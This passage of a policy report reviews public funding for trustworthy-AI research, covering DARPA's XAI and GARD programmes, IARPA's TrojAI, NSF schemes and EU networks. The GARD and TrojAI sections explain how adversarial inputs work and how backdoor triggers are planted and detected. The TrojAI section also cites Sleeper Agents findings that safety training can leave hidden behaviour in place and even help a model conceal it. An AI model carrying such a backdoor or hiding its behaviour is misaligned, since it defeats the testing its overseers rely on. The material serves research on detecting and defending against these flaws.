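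The estimated benefit of GPS is much smaller if a ground-based radio system would have worked nearly as well than if nothing would have replaced it. The assumed alternative matters most in telecommunications, which uses GPS signals to synchronize its networks and accounts for about half of the total estimated benefit.

The $1.4 trillion also can't be read as a return on research, because it leaves out the cost of building, launching and running the satellites, most of which was not research, and the money that firms spent on their own products. Accounting for the delay between spending and benefit reduces the figure further. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of benefit that arrives 40 years after the spending is worth less than 7 cents. Analysts also chose to study GPS because it had succeeded, so it is not a representative case.

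### Why safety research does not appear in these estimates

Patents, drug sales and national output all measure things that people make and sell. The benefit of safety research is often that an accident does not happen, and national accounts have no entry for that. Repairs after an accident can even add to measured output. Some research on trustworthy AI would show up in these measures, since more reliable systems let firms do more, but customers already pay for much of that research.

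Economists have faced this problem in medicine, where the main benefit is a longer life. Jones and Summers tried to include this benefit by putting a money value on the extra years, which raised their baseline estimate of the return from $13.3 to between $15.8 and $31.9. They call these figures especially speculative, although death rates are among the best statistics governments have. Researchers can also count car crashes before and after the introduction of airbags.

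The returns to research that prevents rare disasters are hard to measure from past experience. Suppose a research programme halves the yearly chance of an AI accident that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 before the programme, the programme saves an average of $500 million a year. If it was 1 in 100,000, the programme saves $5 million. Twenty years without an accident would not show which was true, because even without the programme, the chance of that is 98% in the first case and 99.98% in the second.

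A funder can still measure whether a method works, as DARPA did when it had hackers attack its quadcopter. But to put a dollar value on the improvement, the funder would need to know how many real attacks the new software would prevent and how much damage those attacks would have done.

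## US defence and intelligence programmes on explanation and robustness

Between 2017 and 2020, US defence and intelligence agencies started three managed programmes on the weaknesses of machine-learning models. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, funded models that explain their outputs to users. Another DARPA programme, GARD, funded research on defences against inputs designed to mislead a model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI to detect hidden behaviour planted in a model. All three began with models that were very small by today's standards. They produced tests and software that other researchers can use, but no general solution to these problems.

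### Models that explain themselves

Unlike the hand-written rules of MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, a neural network's weights do not show why it labelled a picture as a truck. DARPA planned its explainable AI programme, XAI, in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed for prospective contractors the questions a user should be able to answer, such as why a system did something, when it will fail and how to correct its errors. DARPA's intended user was an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give a drone, rather than an engineer.

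Gunning expected DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme to fund 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, lists the 11 teams that DARPA chose, seven of them led by universities, and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $17.4 million for XAI in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. A related programme, Assured Autonomy, worked on safety guarantees for machines that learn and cost nearly as much. In 2018 the two programmes received almost half of the money in DARPA's budget line for "artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis".

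The Defense Department counted all this work as applied research, but most of it was fundamental in the broader sense because the teams were looking for general methods.

In one of the three approaches, teams changed a neural network so that its internal parts matched things people recognize. Raytheon BBN, for example, worked on a system that could identify a bicycle and give its two wheels and handlebars as the reason. In another approach, teams replaced the network with a type of model whose structure is easier to read.

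In the remaining approach, researchers treat the model as a black box and experiment on it. Suppose a model gives a 93% probability that a picture shows a cat. If covering the ears lowers the figure to 40%, while covering the background lowers it only to 92%, the model evidently relied on the ears and not the background. Charles River Analytics similarly added and removed concepts, such as parts of a scene, measured the effect on the model, and used the results to build a causal explanation.

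This approach works on any model, but its explanations are approximate. If the model can recognize a cat from either its ears or its whiskers, covering either one alone won't change the result, and a careless experimenter will conclude that neither matters.

DARPA started from the belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, and illustrated it with a graph that Gunning and Aha call "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the points on it. One of the programme's results suggests that accuracy and explainability need not conflict. A technique called guided zoom checks whether a model is using the same kind of evidence for a new picture as it used in training, and reconsiders the model's prediction if not. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's DARPA presentation on the results, reports that the technique raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on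 dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are small, although the gain on birds removes about 15% of the errors.

### Testing explanations on people

DARPA required the teams to test their explanations on users, because researchers can easily convince themselves that an explanation is clear. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, worked with the psychology team to prepare a common plan for the experiments. Some participants would receive full explanations, some partial ones and some none, while a control group would use an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The experimenters would assess how satisfied participants were, whether they could predict what the system would do next, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

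These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and its users accept 70% of them but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If an added explanation makes every answer sound more convincing and raises acceptance to 90%, they accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The users would report more trust, and their average results might improve, but they would catch fewer of the system's mistakes. In a task where a single mistake is very serious, the explanation has done harm. An experimenter can detect this only by measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

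Turek counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but this is the least informative result because they might also prefer a persuasive system that is wrong. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. In some cases, the effort of interpreting an explanation made people do worse.

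The most encouraging result is that explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. An explanation that merely made people agree with the system would have had the opposite effect. But this is DARPA's summary of its own programme, and Turek does not say how large the effects were or how many studies found no benefit. Each team also chose its own test problem in the first phase, which makes it hard to compare different kinds of explanation.

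In one study, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked with radiologists on X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. The software showed examples of what it had learned, chosen to teach users why it had reached its answer. The radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition. They had learned how the model behaved, which would help them test it, but the result does not show that their diagnoses improved.

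A team at Oregon State University built displays that explained an AI system's choices and asked two groups of people to find faults in the system. One group also used the after-action review, a routine borrowed from the army in which participants work through what happened and why. That group found "far more bugs with greater consistency", according to the university. It missed fewer faults, and more of the faults it reported were real. Both groups had explanations, so the improvement came from giving people a method for using them. DARPA extended the team's funding by a year.

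A team at Berkeley also let users correct a self-driving program by giving it written rules, which supplied knowledge the program had failed to learn. Turek reports that this made the driving safer and increased trust far more than explanations alone did. The greater trust would have been a problem if the driving had not also become safer.

XAI's software toolkit outlasted the programme, but the programme's method of testing explanations may prove more useful. Its techniques for producing explanations suited models that classify images or play simple games. A language model can easily produce a fluent account of its own reasoning, with no guarantee that it is true. The experiments DARPA required, in which people try to predict a system's behaviour and catch its errors, can be applied to such accounts without much change.

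### GARD and inputs made to mislead

When DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019, it used the widely cited example of a model for self-driving cars that classified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

A perceptron shows why even small changes to a picture can work. Suppose it gives each pixel's brightness *x*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ and reports a stop sign if the weighted total is high enough. An attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*. If every change goes in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

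*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

If an image has 10,000 pixels and each weight has size 0.01, deliberately changing every pixel by 1% of full brightness can lower the total by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. The deliberate change has 100 times the effect and is no easier to see. Networks with many layers are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can add up in much the same way. Testing a model on noisy pictures therefore reveals little about how well it would withstand an attack.

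By 2019 researchers had published dozens of defences, but most worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind, as DARPA complained when it launched the programme. Part of the difficulty is that a defence is only as good as its result against the worst possible attack, and testing can never prove that no worse attack exists. If a defended model still labels 90% of pictures correctly under one attack, 85% under another and 10% under a third, its true robustness is at most 10%. A researcher who stops after the first two attacks will publish 85%.

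Some defences also interfered with the test instead of fixing the model. Programs that search for misleading inputs usually make small changes to an input and keep those that make the model less sure of the right answer. A designer can disrupt this search, for instance by rounding the pixel values so that tiny changes seem to have no effect. The defence then looks excellent because the standard search no longer finds the misleading inputs, but they still exist and another kind of search can find them. A fair test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts to it, as DARPA's hackers could when they had the quadcopter's source code.

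DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for better theory, broader defences and better tests. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. IBM and Google Research helped to build the programme's shared tools.

DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, offers researchers four things:

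- Armory, a platform for running the same attacks on different defences and repeating the results
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a set of pictures for testing whether printed patches mislead systems that detect objects
- a self-study collection from Google Research with "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common idea

According to DARPA, the toolbox started outside the programme as a way for academics to share code, and GARD paid to develop it into a standard. Besides misleading inputs, the library covers attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model or extract private information from it.

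The programme's manager told Executive Gov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences. The manager also compared the plan with cryptography in comments to MeriTalk, saying that designers in that field publish their methods and invite others to break them. The comparison suits the tests but makes the defences sound stronger than they are, because cryptographers have codes that survived decades of such attacks and AI researchers have no defences with a similar record.

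GARD's main aim was a defence against broad categories of attack, and none of the four items is one. The test software was still a good use of public money, because often nobody will pay for shared tests, as with other standards, and because a researcher with a promising defence has some reason to prefer an easy test.

### TrojAI and hidden behaviour

An attacker with access to a model before its release can plant an error in it rather than search for inputs that mislead it. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures the wrong label. The model learns its normal task but also learns to give the wrong label when the trigger appears. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a trojan or a backdoor, and some have planted one by altering well under 1% of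 the training data.

IARPA worried that agencies were buying or downloading models whose training they couldn't inspect. It announced TrojAI in February 2019, started work in 2020, and asked four research teams to examine finished models for trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

NIST ran the programme as a series of public contests. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. For each contest, NIST published some of the models with the answers and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on its own offline machines so that nobody could inspect the secret models by hand. DARPA's speech recognition tests in the 1980s had followed a similar principle.

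A detector had to give each model a probability *p* of containing a trojan. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a model with a trojan and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one, averaged over all the models, with lower scores being better. For a clean model, a probability of 0.9 scores 2.3 and a probability of 1.0 scores infinity. Teams learned never to express certainty, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities that they could have spent improving their detectors.

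The organizers eventually switched their main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojan model a higher probability of containing a trojan than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two trojan models 0.55 and 0.52, and two clean models 0.50 and 0.40. Its AUC is 1, because both trojan models rank above both clean ones. Its cross-entropy is 0.61, hardly better than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

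A high AUC can still mislead a buyer, because half of the contest models had trojans and very few models on the market do. If a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, nine out of ten of its alarms in the contest would be correct. Among 10,000 downloaded models of which 10 have trojans, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

### How the detectors worked

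The teams settled on two methods. In the first, weight analysis, a program calculates statistics about a model's weights, such as their average and maximum, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or tampered with. This is fast because the program doesn't run the model. It worked best on small models, since a trojan changes only a tiny part of a large one. A big network doing a simple task also has many weights it doesn't need, which makes a trojan easier to hide.

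Trigger inversion searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If nine labels need changes to a quarter of the picture and the tenth needs only a small patch, the patch is probably a trigger. The method takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge that it was probably the most successful in the contests, especially as the models grew.

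False alarms were a problem throughout, because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that can behave much like planted triggers. The misleading inputs that GARD studied can also behave this way. The similarity was useful in one respect, because methods for finding sabotage also found ordinary safety flaws.

Detectors did not transfer well. One that worked on pictures often failed on text, and many teams tuned theirs to the details of a particular contest. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, which supports Arrow's advice to start with many approaches.

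Trigger inversion also provided an unusual test of whether explanations help people, because the right answer is known. In 2024 a separate contest hid 16 trojans in an image model and asked entrants to produce recognizable pictures of the triggers. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The TrojAI entry used one AI system to describe the recovered trigger in words and another to redraw it more clearly. The table gives some of its results.

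| Actual trigger | The software's description | People who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | a clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Fork | a fork on a plate | 85% |
| Green star | a green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Elephant skin | a plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Apple | someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

This entry had the second-highest average in the contest. People recognized five of the 12 triggers the organizers had revealed in advance more than three-quarters of the time. For three others they did clearly worse than guessing, which means the pictures misled them, and they had no way to tell.

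In a joint project between XAI and TrojAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that let users generate and test possible triggers. According to Turek, a person using the tool in September 2020 outperformed the automated detectors of the time. The project also found that an approximate trigger is enough to set off a trojan, so attackers could exploit trojans planted by others.

### Removing a trojan

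Large models are expensive to replace, so in its later years TrojAI also held contests for removing trojans. NIST scored these by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept).

Suppose a trigger works every time before treatment and 20% of the time afterwards, while normal accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. Fidelity is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Despite this fairly high score, an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly will soon succeed.

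Results for language models were much worse. On a results page from late 2024 that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. NIST's sample entry scored 0.45, and four of the other entries scored lower. The teams did better on image models, where some retraining methods seemed promising. The final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that a treated model is clean.

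### What language models changed

IARPA announced TrojAI in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights. The programme could not work on large language models until 2023, when Meta chose to release the weights of its LLaMA models. Only 194 of the 19,264 test models, or 1%, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete, even though four teams separated clean and tampered models perfectly in their April 2024 contest on language models. The secret test set had only 12 models, and the organizers had admitted only tampered models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.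 Such triggers can still be good enough for an attacker whose model will have millions of users. On smaller models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers had lowered the AUC of a typical detector by less than 0.05.

The triggers have also changed. In the early contests they were particular words or patches on pictures. Reese and colleagues describe later research in which the trigger is a whole topic, such as computer science, and the hidden behaviour is to ignore safety rules. Trigger inversion depends on searching through possible triggers, but there are too many ways of raising a topic to search them all.

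Standard safety training does not reliably remove hidden behaviour from language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that the final report discusses, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted such behaviour in models and then applied standard safety training. The behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour. Results from BackdoorLLM, a test collection whose 2025 version the final report cites, also suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some kinds of trojan.

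One simple technique, the linear probe, did better. It is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron, trained to detect a certain behaviour as it happens. On the language models from the April 2024 contest, the best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Probes were nearly perfect when the hidden response came straight after the trigger (0.998) and weaker when it could come anywhere later (0.865). However, the researchers trained them on examples of the trojan at work, which a buyer who suspects that a model contains a trojan would not have, so probes are more useful for monitoring known problems than for discovering unknown ones.

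TrojAI's test models are its most durable product. NIST published large sets of them, and Reese and colleagues say they have become a standard benchmark, though fewer outside researchers joined the contests than IARPA had hoped. Anyone can use them to compare a new detector with older ones, but the models predate the current generation. The programme did not cover long-reasoning models, speech models or autonomous agents. Extending the benchmark to the most capable models would require a frontier company to let researchers plant trojans in copies of them. The final report says that TrojAI "is ending too soon" and that other DARPA and IARPA programmes plan to continue the work.

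## The National Science Foundation's grants for trustworthy AI

Unlike DARPA and IARPA, the NSF mostly funds problems that researchers choose themselves. Between 2019 and 2023 it also started three schemes for trustworthy AI: fairness grants with Amazon, safety grants with Open Philanthropy, and a university institute, TRAILS, with NIST. These schemes were small compared with the NSF's other AI spending, and by late 2026 researchers could no longer apply for new awards of any of these types.

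### Three schemes with partners

The Fairness in AI programme made grants in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The NSF and Amazon planned to contribute about $10 million each, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The last call offered $600,000 to $1 million per project, and Amazon Science reports that 13 projects won grants.

One topic the NSF suggested was proving that some definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a lender's program predicts perfectly who will repay, and that 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 20 of 100 in another. If the program approves everyone who would repay and no one else, the approval rates are 50% and 20%. To make the rates equal, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A better program can't remove this conflict, because this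 one already makes no mistakes.

One of the 11 projects that NSF (2021) announced was on fairness in medicine. Its researchers set out to find which facts about patients, such as age, weight or employment status, can make a system perform badly for particular groups.

The NSF's narrower safety scheme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that contain machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of this. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would test it. The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a model more accurate, as well as defences against attackers, the subject of DARPA's GARD programme.

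In June 2024 the NSF announced 11 safety projects worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving car software by creating rare but realistic situations in which it might fail, then improve the software to prevent the same failures. Only two of the projects, one led by Harvard and the other by UCLA, were clearly about AI that generates text or other content. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods of learning.

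TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, began in May 2023 with a $20 million award. It was one of seven new AI institutes, which received $140 million in total. The University of Maryland leads it, with researchers from George Washington University, Morgan State and Cornell. They work on new algorithms and study how people decide whether to trust AI, how the public can take part in designing it, and how governments should oversee it. In University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the institute's director, Hal Daumé, warns that people may rely on AI for things it cannot do, or avoid systems that would help them. Researchers in DARPA's explainable AI programme had looked for the same mistakes in their user studies.

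In August 2026 TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five small projects at its member universities. In one, engineers at George Washington University are trying to make drones safer in cities. Their drones use models that interpret images and language together, and the engineers want these models to respond faster and make fewer mistakes. They will test the models in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles.

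### How the NSF chose projects

An NSF programme officer usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts, who judge how much it could add to knowledge and how much it could benefit society. For the safety grants, they also judged the applicant's definition of safety and plan for testing it. The programme officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation, and a division director decides. Across all subjects, the NSF was funding about 11,000 of 55,000 proposals a year in 2021, or one in five.

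Competition for an institute takes longer. Teams first submit a short proposal, the NSF gives advice on it, and the teams then submit a full one. The NSF may also interview finalists by video before choosing.

Experts can pick the strongest proposals, but only from those that researchers submit. This may explain why so few of the safety projects dealt with generative AI, even though ChatGPT was already famous when the NSF published the call for proposals. A DARPA manager could have required every team to work on language models, but managers can back the wrong methods, as they did in the Strategic Computing program.

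The partners had different amounts of access to this process. The table follows the NSF's three calls for proposals.

| | Amazon | Open Philanthropy | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could observe the review | no | yes | yes |
| Could see proposals | no | yes | yes |
| NSF consulted it on the final choice | no | no | yes |
| Could get reports on funded projects | yes, written for Amazon | yes | yes |

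The NSF made the final decision in all three schemes. NIST had the largest role because it was both a research partner and a funder. The NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, the call that led to TRAILS, asked the winning team to work closely with NIST on measurements, test collections and certification methods.

Amazon's involvement attracted the most criticism. In 2019 AIwire reported that sceptics feared Amazon and other technology companies would have undue influence over standards of fairness. During selection, Amazon learned only how many proposals and institutions had entered and how the ratings were distributed, so it could not favour particular applicants. It had more influence afterwards, when it paid researchers through its own contracts or gifts and could require them to attend meetings and host visits. It also received a free licence to use any invention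 from the projects.

The NSF and Amazon required researchers to release their code under licences that let any company use it, even in products whose own code is secret. Amazon's rivals could therefore benefit from the code as much as Amazon did, which is the kind of spillover that justifies public money. But only the NSF and Amazon were guaranteed free use of the patents.

None of these safeguards applied to the choice of subject, where partners probably had the most influence. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The safety call's list of failures to prevent included systems that are good at pursuing the wrong objective, a central concern of alignment research. A partner's interest in a subject can determine whether it gets a dedicated scheme, though it does not make the research worse.

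### How much goes to trustworthy AI

Researchers can also study trustworthy AI with NSF grants that do not carry that label. To estimate the NSF's total funding for this work, the Federation of American Scientists examined grants from the agency's computing directorate, its main funder of AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. A search for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" found about 1,000 awards a year, many of which were not about AI. The federation drew a random sample of 100 awards from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and classified each by its main purpose. It then removed the awards that were not about AI and calculated how the remaining money was divided among the purposes.

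About 10% to 15% of the AI funding each year went to projects mainly about trustworthiness, with no clear trend. The share over the five years was about 18% if projects with trustworthiness as a secondary aim are included. The rest went to making AI more capable or applying it in other fields.

| Research area | Share of AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% a year |
| Interpretability | about 2% a year |
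| Fairness | about 2% a year |
| Privacy, according to the study's summary | rose from 0.1% to about 5% |
| Privacy, according to the study's main text | rose from under 1% to over 6% |

The two descriptions of privacy match for the start of the period but differ for the end. The difference matters little because the sample is too small to distinguish 5% from 6%.

The other small shares are just as uncertain. Suppose 60 of the 100 awards sampled each year were about AI and all awards were the same size. A 2% share is then 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 awards a year, or six in five years. If 2% of all AI awards were for interpretability, a sample of 60 would contain none 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Six awards out of 300 are compatible with a true share between about 0.7% and 4.3%. Funding for interpretability could have doubled during the period without the study detecting it. Awards actually differ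 in size, so one large grant can change a year's figure considerably.

The overall share is more reliable. On the same assumptions, 37 awards out of 300 would give a share of 12%, with a range of about 9% to 16%. This range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in sorting the awards. Abstracts also describe what researchers intend to do rather than what they achieve.

The study puts dedicated schemes at about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the NSF's nearly $800 million for AI. All trustworthy AI research received 10% to 15%. The percentages do not cover exactly the same grants, but they suggest that most of the money for trustworthy AI research came through ordinary programmes. Closing a dedicated scheme therefore does not end NSF support for its subject. The study also misses some money from partners. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with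 Amazon* states that the public award records for the fairness programme leave out Amazon's contribution.

The Federation recommended larger dedicated schemes and more work on large models such as GPT-4. It also wanted the NSF to consider asking every AI applicant how their project would make AI more trustworthy. Whether the NSF was spending too little depends on what extra research would achieve, which the Federation's percentages don't measure. The percentages are also becoming out of date, because the sample ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

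### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The NSF now says it spends over $700 million a year on AI. This is lower than the Federation's figure, but the two may not count the same programmes. If 10% to 15% of the NSF's figure still went to trustworthy AI, that would be roughly $70 million to $105 million a year.

FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports that since President Trump returned to office in 2025, the NSF has cancelled some awards and tried to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not report how many AI grants were cancelled. Fairness research is especially vulnerable to these cuts because it often measures how AI treats people of different races or sexes. TRAILS was still making awards in August 2026, although its founders had promised to support communities that AI developers often ignore.

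Another institute, AI2ES, led by the University of Oklahoma, studied trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. It received about $20 million over five years. The award ran its planned course and the NSF did not renew it in 2025, though *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025) described this as cutting off funding. The NSF gave no specific reason and said that more awards were possible if Congress provided the money.

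According to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, the decision put at risk a collaboration among seven universities. One of them, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, had supported about 50 students through the institute. A retired government meteorologist said that AI2ES had worked to make AI forecasts that forecasters could understand and trust. Smaller grants could pay for parts of this research, but the institute's director, Amy McGovern, argued that they would not bring so many institutions together.

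The White House also proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026, but Congress made only a modest cut, according to Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting the budget of NIST, the NSF's partner in TRAILS, by $993 million, or 54%. According to APS News (2026), the 54% figure overstates the effect on NIST's own work, because the agency's 2026 budget of $1.8 billion included $662 million for outside construction and local projects. Without that money, the proposed cut is about 28%.

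In August 2026 the NSF announced a dozen funding opportunities worth $1.5 billion. They cover computing, physics, biology, astronomy and other sciences, so not all of the money is for AI. The NSF can pay the full amount only if Congress provides it.

No dedicated scheme for trustworthy AI was open to new applicants by then. Fairness grants had their last deadline in August 2021 and safety grants in January 2024. The NSF has archived both calls, although the longest safety grants can run for four years. It last invited proposals for new AI institutes in August 2023. In September 2026, Granted AI found no future deadlines on that programme's page. TRAILS gives its small grants to researchers at its own universities. Other researchers must compete in the NSF's general programmes or look to AI Forge, a new joint programme with DARPA.

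### Shared computing

The NSF also supports researchers' computing needs, mainly through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers computing power, data, software and training that they could not afford alone. In 2025 Taufer and colleagues complained that Congress had neither fully authorized nor funded it. The NSF has since announced a centre to run it and chosen ten datasets to add, but still called it a pilot in late 2026.

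In August 2026 the NSF announced another $100 million for regional computing hubs, which it will run with states, universities, companies and charities. That is about what OpenAI reportedly spent on developing GPT-4. Public computing on this scale cannot match that of the frontier companies, but much research on trustworthy AI does not require training a new model. Researchers can study the internals of a trained model with far less computing if its developer has released the weights.

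The NSF has also committed $75 million, and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for scientists. The models are meant for work in fields such as biology and materials science, but interpretability researchers will be able to examine them too. More public computers would not solve the problem of closed models. Taufer and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to give outsiders the access needed to evaluate their systems, especially outsiders who might compete with them.

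### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is a much larger effort to use AI in science. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. The average award was about $13 million, 13 times the average for the NSF's safety projects. The total was about eight times what the Federation estimated the NSF spent on dedicated trustworthy AI schemes in a year.

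One Genesis team will use AI to design enzymes, another to find ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a third to help operate particle accelerators. The Federation's researchers would have classified most of this work as applying AI to other fields. The project closest to reliability research is at Argonne National Laboratory, where scientists will use AI to write, speed up and verify software for supercomputers. This could make scientific software more reliable, but it isn't research on whether the AI itself is reliable.

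Scientists who use AI will discover some of its failures. If a model designs an enzyme that does not work, a laboratory test will show it. The scientists, who need a working enzyme, can then try another design without learning why the model was wrong. A researcher studying reliability would want to explain the error and predict when the model will make it again. A programme that judges its projects by scientific discoveries gives its teams little reason to do that research.

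## The European Union's research networks on trustworthy AI

The European Union made trustworthy AI an official aim in 2019. One of its main ways of funding the research is the network of excellence, a grant that pays dozens of laboratories in different countries to work together. The networks have produced many papers, some shared tests and a doctoral programme. Their results are much less visible in the technical standards on which the EU's AI law depends.

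### From guidelines to research calls

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented its guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
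- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Most of these also appear in NIST's list. The main additions are human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment, which make the EU's definition broad enough to include research on saving energy.

The group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, but nobody had to use it. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), an audit of the EU's AI plans, points out that even the Commission did not have to follow the guidelines when it awarded research grants.

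The call that created the first networks described trustworthy AI as "the trademark for AI 'made in Europe'", according to *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, a page in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The Commission evidently hoped that trust would help European companies compete.

In 2021 the European Commission issued a €36 million call, listed on CORDIS, titled *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*. Applicants had to choose one of five areas: new methods of learning and reasoning, transparency, energy efficiency, AI on small devices, or AI that interacts with large groups of people. A team could therefore win funding to shrink a model to fit inside a sensor, even if the smaller model was no more reliable.

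Current projects are just as varied. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), published by HaDEA, the agency that manages the grants, describes six. TRUMAN develops defences against attacks on security, privacy and fairness, and FAITH is working on a way to assess trustworthiness in seven fields, from robotics to education. TURING, by contrast, builds models of physical systems such as turbulence and the weather. These models are meant to be reliable, as any scientific model should be, but the project's main purpose is better simulation.

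### What a network pays for

A network funds both research and connections between researchers. The Commission asked the first networks to write a common research agenda, exchange staff, run doctoral programmes with industry and share their findings with other laboratories. Each could give up to 20% of its funding as small grants to recipients outside the network.

Each member of these networks receives little money. TAILOR, one of the first four networks, received €12 million over four years and had 54 partners. The average was about €56,000 per partner per year, which might pay for one junior researcher. The teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme were expected to receive at least $800,000 a year each, more than ten times as much.

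The Commission also gives researchers more control than DARPA does. A DARPA manager sets a technical goal, hires teams to reach it and has someone else test the results. The Commission chooses a group of laboratories, which then write their own agenda and divide the work among themselves. The Commission's method suits a field in which nobody knows the best approach, and it brings in laboratories from countries with little AI research of their own. But no outsider has the job of telling the laboratories that a line of work has failed.

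Reviewers may have few groups to choose from. The official notices in Ideal-ist's *NGI Tech Review (CSA)* show that the €36 million call for trustworthy AI attracted 38 proposals, while the call for a network on safe and secure AI attracted two. This is partly because a network is supposed to include the leading laboratories, which leaves few to form a rival.

It is hard to say how much research the networks added. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* credits the first generation with nearly 4,000 publications. The four networks and VISION, a smaller project that coordinated them, cost €50 million, or about €12,500 per publication. A paper usually costs far more than that in salaries alone, so other funders must have paid for much of the work.

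### TAILOR: combining learning with reasoning

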